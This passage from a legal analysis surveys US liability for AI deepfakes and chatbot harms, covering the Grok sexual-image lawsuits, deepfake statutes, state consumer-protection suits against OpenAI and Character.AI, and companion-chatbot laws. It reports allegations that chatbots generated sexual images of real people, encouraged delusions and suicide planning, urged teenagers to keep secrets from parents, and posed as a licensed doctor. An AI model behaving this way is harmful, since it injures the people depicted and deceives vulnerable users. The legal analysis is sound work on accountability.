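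Cheong and colleagues write that Alex has protection in California or Illinois but no such safeguards in other states. They overstate California's law, which gives Alex almost no right to sue, and overlook Texas and Washington. They also leave out appropriation, which most states recognize without a biometric statute. MemoryMate sells copies of real people, so Alex could argue in almost any state that the company used Alex's voice for its own benefit.

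## Who is liable for sexual and other deepfakes?

Someone who shares a sexual deepfake is usually liable, but the company whose tool made it often is not, because most deepfake laws penalize publication. The person who makes the image and the platform that hosts it could also be responsible. The developer's liability matters because victims often have nobody else to sue. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them.

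| Law | Maker | Sharer | Platform | Tool developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, 2025) | Not for making alone | Yes, as a crime | Must remove the image on request | Only if it also publishes the image |
| Federal civil action (2022) | No | Yes, if the law covers fakes | Section 230 usually protects it | Only if it also discloses the image |
| DEFIANCE Act (federal bill, not law) | Yes | Yes | Only if it acts knowingly | Only if it knowingly made the image |
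| California | Only if the maker also discloses it | Yes | If it knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids disclosure | Same as for a platform |
| New York | No | Yes | Section 230 usually protects it | Only if it also discloses the image |
| Minnesota "nudification" ban (on hold) | No | No | If it offers such a tool | Yes |

### Federal law

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or was intended to, that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that what it shows is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two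 years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also criminalizes some threats to publish a forgery, but not making one and keeping it private.

Other federal laws fill that gap for some images of children. Child-pornography law covers an image altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct, and possessing one is a crime. Victims can sue offenders for $150,000 without proving the amount of their losses.

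Since May 19, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required platforms that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but the victim has to send another request for each new fake. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and can seek more than $50,000 per violation, but victims can't sue under the Act if a platform ignores their requests. Platforms have more reason to delete too much than too little, since the Act protects good-faith removals and sets no penalty for false requests.

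A 2022 federal statute lets victims sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them while knowing that they did not consent, or recklessly ignoring that possibility, and they can recover $150,000 plus legal fees. But Congress wrote the statute with real images in mind, and it doesn't mention synthetic ones. It also gives victims little recourse against platforms. In a case that The Volokh Conspiracy described in February 2026, a court rejected a claim against X over the spread of commercial pornography, which the statute generally excludes, and added that Section 230 barred the claim anyway.

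The DEFIANCE Act would extend the 2022 right to sue to deepfakes. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, requested and received one, or held one intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Labeling the image as fake would not be a defense. The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted by late November. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reports that Hilton lobbied for the bill on November 17 and says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. If the House doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

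Even if the bill passes, its use of the word "knowingly" could protect developers. A company can argue that it didn't know what a particular user asked its software to draw, much as AI companies argue in libel cases that nobody there knew about the false sentence. That argument would be weaker for a company whose product is designed to make fake nudes of people.

### State law: California, New York and Minnesota

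California has let victims of sexual deepfakes sue since 2020. The original law covered people who created and disclosed the material, and people who disclosed what others had made. A 2025 amendment, AB 621, added anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids that conduct. It also let public prosecutors sue and raised the maximum damages available without proof of loss to $50,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

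AB 621 is strictest toward services whose primary purpose is to make sexual deepfakes. It presumes that their operators know the people depicted did not consent. Companies that help keep such a service running, such as payment processors, can also be liable if they continue for 30 days after receiving evidence of what it does. The law makes no such presumption of knowledge about the developer of a general image generator, so a plaintiff would have to prove that the developer was at least reckless.

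New York's 2021 law is narrower. Victims can sue someone who discloses or publishes a sexually explicit deepfake, but not someone who only makes one, and the law leaves Section 230 protection intact.

Minnesota instead targets the tool. Its ban, which took effect on August 1, 2026, bars websites, software developers and others from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means making a realistic image that shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that penalties run up to $500,000 and that victims can sue for damages.

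xAI, the Elon Musk company that developed the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the ban took effect. Its main argument is that the law violates the First Amendment. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. It also said the ban could cover satire, such as a picture of Governor J.B. Pritzker and former governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

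Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification law on September 4, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to sue. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, notes that xAI had by then changed Grok in Minnesota, which the judge took into account. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of who will win.

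xAI's First Amendment argument is stronger than the public reaction to Grok might suggest. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images, partly because that law applied only when the person depicted had not consented. The definition of "nudify" doesn't mention consent, so it could cover an adult altering a photo of herself. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) likewise faults the ban for not being narrowly tailored. Minnesota replies that xAI is attacking the whole law at once, and so must show that its unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones. That is a demanding test when most uses of these tools are as ugly as the ones legislators heard about. One witness said that a man she had trusted for 20 years had made pornographic images of her and more than 80 other women.

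### Grok in early 2026

In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. On Musk's social network, X, people could ask Grok to alter a photo someone else had posted, and Grok would post the result publicly. By January, X was full of sexualized pictures, mostly of women. A study cited in the Minnesota memorandum estimated that users made 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. The estimate doesn't show how many of the images were unlawful.

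Many of the Grok images were probably outside the deepfake statutes. Bloomberg Law reports that the woman who filed the first class action had posted a photo of herself fully clothed and woke up to find that Grok had put her in a revealing bikini. The two federal statutes require nudity or sexually explicit conduct, and the California and New York laws have similar limits. Minnesota's ban would be more likely to apply, because state law counts breasts, buttocks and inner thighs as intimate parts. xAI complains that this breadth makes the ban cover harmless swimwear pictures.

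X also did not yet have to remove images within 48 hours, because that duty began in May. The ban on knowingly publishing forgeries was already in force, but prosecutors would have had to show that someone at the company knew about a particular image that Grok had posted.

#### The lawsuits

Victims have therefore relied mostly on older kinds of legal claims, including product liability, privacy and emotional distress. KQED reports that one plaintiff in a proposed class action posted a photo on January 1 and says Grok published at least six altered versions over the next two days. In March three Tennessee teenagers sued over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made from their photos, and two Arkansas families filed similar suits in July. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on Grok's own abusive outputs, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images,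 Survivor Says*.

California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under state consumer-protection laws, as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports.

xAI has also fought over where the cases belong. Ashley St. Clair, who sued over sexual images of her, argues that Grok is a public nuisance, a claim that could let a court restrict the tool itself. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports xAI's response that she had accepted its terms of service by asking Grok to delete the images, and therefore had to sue in Texas. xAI had updated those terms the day after she gave notice that she would sue. In the class action, a California federal judge refused on September 28 to pause the case or move it to Texas, according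 to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames its users. In a statement quoted by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it said that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool and that those people should face prosecution. It says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests. It has also sued users who allegedly evaded its safeguards. None of this settles whether xAI is liable, since the law can hold both a wrongdoer and a careless manufacturer responsible for the same injury. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the Minnesota memorandum.

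#### Is xAI the creator of the images?

No court appears to have decided this question by early December 2026. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the Tennessee teenagers' case against xAI as a possible test of Section 230, which protects the company only if someone else provided the images.

xAI's best argument is that the user picks the victim, supplies the photo and asks for the clothes to come off, while Grok follows instructions. That resembles the open comment box in *Roommates.com*, where the site was not responsible for what subscribers typed. But a comment box doesn't write the comment. The user typed a few words and Grok drew the body, which is the part that makes the image unlawful. Judge Seeborg used similar reasoning in *Bouck*, when he treated text that Meta's AI wrote for scammers as Meta's own creation.

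The plaintiffs also have evidence that xAI shaped what Grok would draw. Virginia alleges that the company marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. It also alleges that xAI published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean the person was underage. If Virginia can prove this, xAI will struggle to call Grok a neutral tool. Section 230 would still probably protect an unrelated website where a user posts an image downloaded from Grok.

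### A sexual replica that only one person sees

The Grok images were public, but in the 2024 study's MemoryMate+ story, only Riley can see the sexual copy of Alex. Cheong and colleagues rated deepfake laws "maybe" for this story.

The company seems less likely to be liable under current laws than "maybe" suggests. California's statute defines disclosure as making material available to the public, and one customer is probably not the public. AB 621 doesn't change this, because a company can be liable for aiding a disclosure only if a disclosure took place. New York also requires disclosure or publication. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, prosecutors could argue that the company "publishes" the images to Riley, but courts usually read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

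The 2022 federal statute defines disclosure to include making an image accessible, which could cover showing it to one person, but the statute may not cover synthetic images at all. The other federal law available to Alex covers fakes but requires publication.

The DEFIANCE Act would help Alex most, because it covers people who knowingly make a deepfake even if they never share it. MemoryMate+ didn't ask for Alex's consent, so it would have trouble denying that it was at least reckless about it. Alex could also sue Riley for requesting and receiving the images. The bill covers only visual depictions, so it wouldn't apply to a replica that had sex only by text or voice. Alex would then have to rely on the privacy and emotional-distress claims.

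### Replicas that are not sexual

Someone whose face or voice appears in a fake advertisement usually relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The details vary by state, but plaintiffs generally must show that the defendant used their identity for its own benefit without consent, and that this harmed them. In many states people who aren't famous can sue too, though celebrities can more easily prove what an endorsement is worth.

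The First Amendment protects some uses of a person's likeness. California courts ask whether the defendant transformed the likeness into something new or mostly copied it. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a state appeals court ruled against the maker of a video game with realistic avatars of a rock band, because the avatars did what the band was famous for. A convincing AI replica is open to the same objection, since its value lies in being a close copy.

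Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state right-of-publicity claims fall within Section 230's intellectual property exception. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal law, reasoning that a platform should not have to comply with many different state rules. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia news anchor, sued after a convenience-store camera image of her appeared in dating advertisements, including one on Facebook. The court let her claim against Facebook proceed because the right of publicity is a form of intellectual property and the exception does not mention federal law.

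*Hepp* follows the statute's wording more closely, though the Ninth Circuit is right that state laws vary widely. The split matters mainly for platforms that host other people's fakes, because an AI company that counts as the creator of a replica loses Section 230 protection in either circuit.

Tennessee has gone further with its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. The act protects voices as well as likenesses, and it covers companies that distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorized replicas of people. As in California, that wording is more likely to cover a specialized cloning app than a general chatbot.

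### Election deepfakes

California passed two laws on deceptive election content in 2024, one regulating platforms and the other speakers, and lost in court on both in August 2025. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws, and X and others joined the litigation. Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 preempted AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. He then ruled that AB 2839, which restricted its distribution near elections, violated the First Amendment. Political speech gets the strongest constitutional protection, and he thought the state could have used less restrictive measures.

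Laws on sexual deepfakes could survive in court despite these rulings. A fake nude of a classmate contributes nothing to public debate, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes matters of public concern. But a state that orders platforms to moderate images will probably face the Section 230 objection that defeated AB 2655.

Minnesota's election law has lasted longer. It punishes people who share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if they know it is fake and intend to harm a candidate or influence the result. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, a federal judge rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides the law but did not rule on the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit left the law in force in a separate case because the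 challenger had waited 16 months to seek an injunction.

None of these election laws was aimed mainly at the company whose AI made the fake. A candidate who wants to sue that company would probably have to sue for defamation, and would have to prove actual malice.

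## What do state consumer-protection suits and new AI laws add?

A state can bring a consumer-protection suit against an AI company without proving that its chatbot injured a particular person. New laws on companion chatbots give companies specific duties, so a user can sue over a missing safeguard without proving that the chatbot was defective. Neither the suits nor the new laws have yet done much to compensate victims. At least eleven states had sued OpenAI by early December 2026, but nobody had reported a judgment in any of those suits. Congress had passed neither a general AI liability law nor one overriding the states' rules.

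### Why a state can sue when a victim can't

Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. Florida's attorney general relied on his state's statute when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" and works to the consumer's detriment.

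Adam Raine's parents have to prove that ChatGPT's design caused his death, whereas Florida's deception claim requires proof that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT. The state can cite deaths as evidence that OpenAI's assurances of safety were false, without showing that any particular person would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

The penalties don't depend on anyone's losses either. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a judge counted one violation for each of 10,000 Floridians who relied on a misleading assurance, OpenAI could owe $100 million. Companies and states often disagree over how to count violations, because one advertisement could count as a single violation or a million.

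A state has other advantages over a private plaintiff. It never agreed to OpenAI's terms of service, so an arbitration clause doesn't bind it. An attorney general can usually demand documents before suing, whereas a private plaintiff has to survive a motion to dismiss first. Bankruptcy normally freezes private suits, but a state can generally continue a case that enforces its consumer laws, though it can't collect any money it wins in the usual way. This matters in the suits two states have brought against Character.AI, which is bankrupt.

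Section 230 is a weak defense to a claim about a company's own advertising, because the company provided that content itself. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. Both defenses are stronger against claims that go beyond advertising. For example, Florida objects to ChatGPT's output when it claims that the chatbot deceives people by using first-person pronouns and emotional language.

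OpenAI has better defenses on the facts. Courts treat vague boasts as puffery that no reasonable customer relies on, and "safety is core to our mission" may be too vague to prove false. Florida's statute also excludes claims for personal injury or death. The state can answer that it wants penalties for deception, not compensation for a death, but that argument is weaker when the state asks for damages.

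### The suits against OpenAI

Four of the ten counts in Florida's complaint rely on the consumer-protection statute, and the others include negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own state courts. Texas followed the same month with a suit that also names Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

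#### Safety

The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan suicide or violence. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." It also alleges that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states also point to OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. The pledge may be the most useful of these to the states, because a judge should be able to check in company records how much computing power the researchers received, which is easier than determining whether OpenAI cares about safety.

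#### Reliability

Florida argues that OpenAI oversold what ChatGPT can do. Its examples include Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm. Florida says the advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

Some of the evidence is weak. The complaint cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events had errors or misrepresented the news. That study covered several chatbots, and errors about the news don't show that ChatGPT is bad at planning crops. OpenAI can also point to the notice in ChatGPT that it makes mistakes. The states will have to argue that a warning inside the product doesn't undo the effect of an advertisement that persuaded someone to use it.

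#### Children's data

Florida claims that OpenAI's violations of the federal children's privacy act are unfair practices under state law. Families can't sue under the federal act, and Florida chose not to. According to the complaint, tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, children can get an account by entering a false birth date, and OpenAI starts collecting data before a user has an account. OpenAI will probably dispute that it actually knew particular children's ages.

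Florida's complaint disclaims any federal claim, and that has already helped the state. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Montana relies on its own privacy law. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

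#### Autonomous agents and public nuisance

Some of the claims go well beyond what OpenAI told consumers. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values. A state judge is unlikely to order that in an advertising case, because there is no agreed way to show alignment and the order would affect research done in another state.

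Florida and California also call OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares, such as public health. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to stop the harm or pay to repair it. New Mexico sued Meta under both consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. A jury awarded the state $375 million in consumer-protection penalties in March 2026, and in August a court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. Other courts are more skeptical. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought public nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

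#### OpenAI's response and the status of the cases

OpenAI told Levy that its version of ChatGPT for teenagers limits exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content. It said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Its spokesman called for policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company."

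The average gives little information about the users the states are worried about, because a few people who used ChatGPT as much as Adam Raine did would barely change it. The safeguards OpenAI has since added don't show that its earlier statements were true, though they may weaken the case for an injunction.

No ruling on the merits of any of these suits had been reported by early December. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on September 28, arguing that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists that request as undecided. Separately, a coalition of state attorneys general has been investigating OpenAI since at least June (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*).

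Kentucky filed the first state suit over chatbot harm, against Character.AI, on January 8, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The suit alleges that the company preyed on children and broke the state's consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In May Pennsylvania sued the company over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor, a claim that Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes as unlicensed practice of medicine. Under Pennsylvania's theory, a court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, but the theory covers only chatbots that pose as professionals.

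### Meta's settlement as a model

The states are following the approach they used against Meta. Attorneys general had accused the company of building features that encouraged children's excessive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for Meta before trial. A trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in August, and Meta settled on August 26, less than ten days later.

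Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal. Only $12 billion of the larger sum is guaranteed, and Meta owes the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The $12 billion is spread over ten years, or $1.2 billion a year from a company worth about $1.4 trillion (OPB, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026). The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a technology-law scholar writing in Fortune (2026).

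The restrictions on Meta's products may matter more than the money:

- Teenagers generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m.
- Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default and offer them a feed that isn't personalized.
- Within a year Meta must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart, with a set level of accuracy.
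- An independent auditor with access to Meta's data and staff reports to a committee of attorneys general.

Most of these duties last ten years. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed Gonzalez Rogers's approval. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the agreement doesn't let private parties sue if Meta breaks it, but also doesn't release the claims of individuals or school districts. Families can still pursue their own suits but get nothing directly from this one. The states can spend the money on, for example, after-school programs and youth mental health.

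The time limits would suit ChatGPT poorly if OpenAI's 15-minute average is right, and they might cut off a student writing an essay. Age checks and an outside auditor would suit it much better. An auditor could measure how often a model discourages suicidal teenagers from getting help, which outsiders can't easily do now. But the Meta auditor's recommendations aren't binding, and Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the public would probably not see the underlying data.

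OpenAI also faces a less unified opponent. Most states sued Meta together in one federal court, which made a single settlement possible, while the suits against OpenAI are in separate state courts. In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan sees attorneys general as newly willing to act quickly against AI developers. Their case against Meta, by comparison, took almost three years to reach trial.

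### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the model for many state laws. Individuals can't sue under the federal ban. The FTC can seek civil penalties mainly when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule, such as the children's privacy rule, so it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers. State attorneys general who can seek $10,000 per violation in a first case are therefore often a greater threat to developers.

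In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but their answers can lead to enforcement.

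The FTC has been more willing to punish exaggerated claims about AI than what AI produces. It made DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", pay $193,000 and stop making claims it couldn't support. But in December 2025 it withdrew an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. The FTC would probably find a suit over false safety claims easier to justify than one over a chatbot's personality.

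### Companion-chatbot laws

California and New York have passed laws that set requirements for chatbot companies in advance, rather than leaving a jury to decide later whether a design was reasonable. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's SB 243 on January 1, 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those designed to simulate a sustained human relationship |
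| Self-harm | Company must have and publish a protocol, including referrals to crisis services | Company must have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to crisis services |
| Telling users it is AI | When a reasonable person might think it was human | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation |
| Extra rules for minors | Break reminders every three hours; measures against sexual content | None |
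| Who enforces it | Injured individuals | Attorney general |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

A companion app in California violates state law if it has no protocol for conversations about suicide. To establish the violation, a user's lawyer doesn't have to prove that the app is a product or that a safer design existed.

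Plaintiffs must still prove causation under SB 243, which lets people sue only if they suffered an injury "as a result of a violation." A family would have to argue that a crisis referral would have changed what happened, which would be difficult against a company whose chatbot had already given many referrals. The law should work best against companies that did nothing.

Both definitions also leave room for dispute over whether they cover general-purpose chatbots. California excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for more than that. New York's definition depends on how a chatbot is designed and requires features such as remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship.

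The laws leave out much of what the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases complain about. Neither law bans flattery or requires companies to alert parents. California's protections for minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, and SB 243 doesn't require it to check, so a company that avoids learning its users' ages could have fewer duties to them than one that asks. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, helps only people who have some other claim.

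More state laws are likely. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* described pressure on chatbot developers from lawmakers of both parties.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products, which would settle the question before the San Francisco court in the ChatGPT cases. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about the product. The federal government and state attorneys general could sue too. A deployer could be liable if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it.

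The bill would help people like Allan Brooks most, because its definition of harm includes emotional distress, which ordinary product law mostly leaves out. It would also limit companies' use of terms of service to escape liability and let states keep stronger protections. A plaintiff would still have to prove a defect and that it caused the harm.

Supporters say developers will test more carefully if they have to pay for the damage. Opponents say that tools with millions of uses are hard to judge by rules made for simple products such as ladders, and that small developers could not afford the lawsuits. The emotional-distress provision is the most likely to produce many weak claims. The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and, like the DEFIANCE Act, will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

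### Could Congress override the states?

Other proposals would displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order with the same goal as the moratorium. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers burdensome and threaten to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require AI to alter truthful answers.

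The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no general federal AI statute. The order therefore also called for federal legislation, but said it should not override state laws on child safety. That exception would probably protect SB 243's rules for minors, but perhaps not its rules for adults.

The White House's March 2026 framework would let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer-protection laws against AI companies, so most of the deception claims against OpenAI could continue. But it would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. Depending on the wording, this limit could end suits like those over the Florida State University shooting, because the user committed the crime.

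Supporters of preemption argue that a model works the same way in every state, and that having to comply with different state laws favors the largest companies. Some also fear that fifty sets of rules would slow the United States in competing with China. Opponents, including many attorneys general from both parties, reply that Congress wants to remove state protections before it has written federal ones.

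The argument about conflicting state rules is reasonable for laws on how developers train or test models, but weak for general consumer-protection and injury law. Carmakers also sell the same car in every state, and they face fifty versions of product liability law. A bill could preempt some state laws and also create a right to sue developers over defective designs, as a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March did. No preemption bill had become law by early December 2026.

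### The 2024 study's proposal

Cheong and colleagues proposed a "Responsible AI Legal Framework" that would write fundamental values into law, set comprehensive safety guidelines and create liability rules suited to how people interact with AI. They were arguing against what the political scientist Robert Kagan calls adversarial legalism, the American habit of resolving conflicts gradually, often through lawsuits, instead of setting rules in advance.

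Legislatures have enacted only a few pieces of this. Some states have passed laws against algorithmic discrimination, which protect one of the five values the study names, but no federal law protects all five. The companion-chatbot laws set safety rules, such as a protocol for suicidal users, for one kind of product and are far from comprehensive. The right to sue under SB 243 comes closest to the liability proposed in the study, but plaintiffs still have to prove causation, which the study lists among the main obstacles.

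Riley, the user who falls for a replica of a former partner, would benefit most from the laws passed so far. MemoryMate looks like a companion chatbot under either state's law. If it had no crisis protocol, Riley could sue in California for the resulting self-harm. SB 243 would not require the company to close the account at the family's request, and it gives no rights to Alex, whom the company copied.

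Consumer-protection law might change the result for SecretEdu, the learning app whose users attacked people at a parade. If the company advertised a neutral study aid while intending to turn students against LGBTQIA+ people, an attorney general could sue it for deceiving the families who signed up. The people attacked would probably get nothing from the penalties, but a court could order the company to stop.
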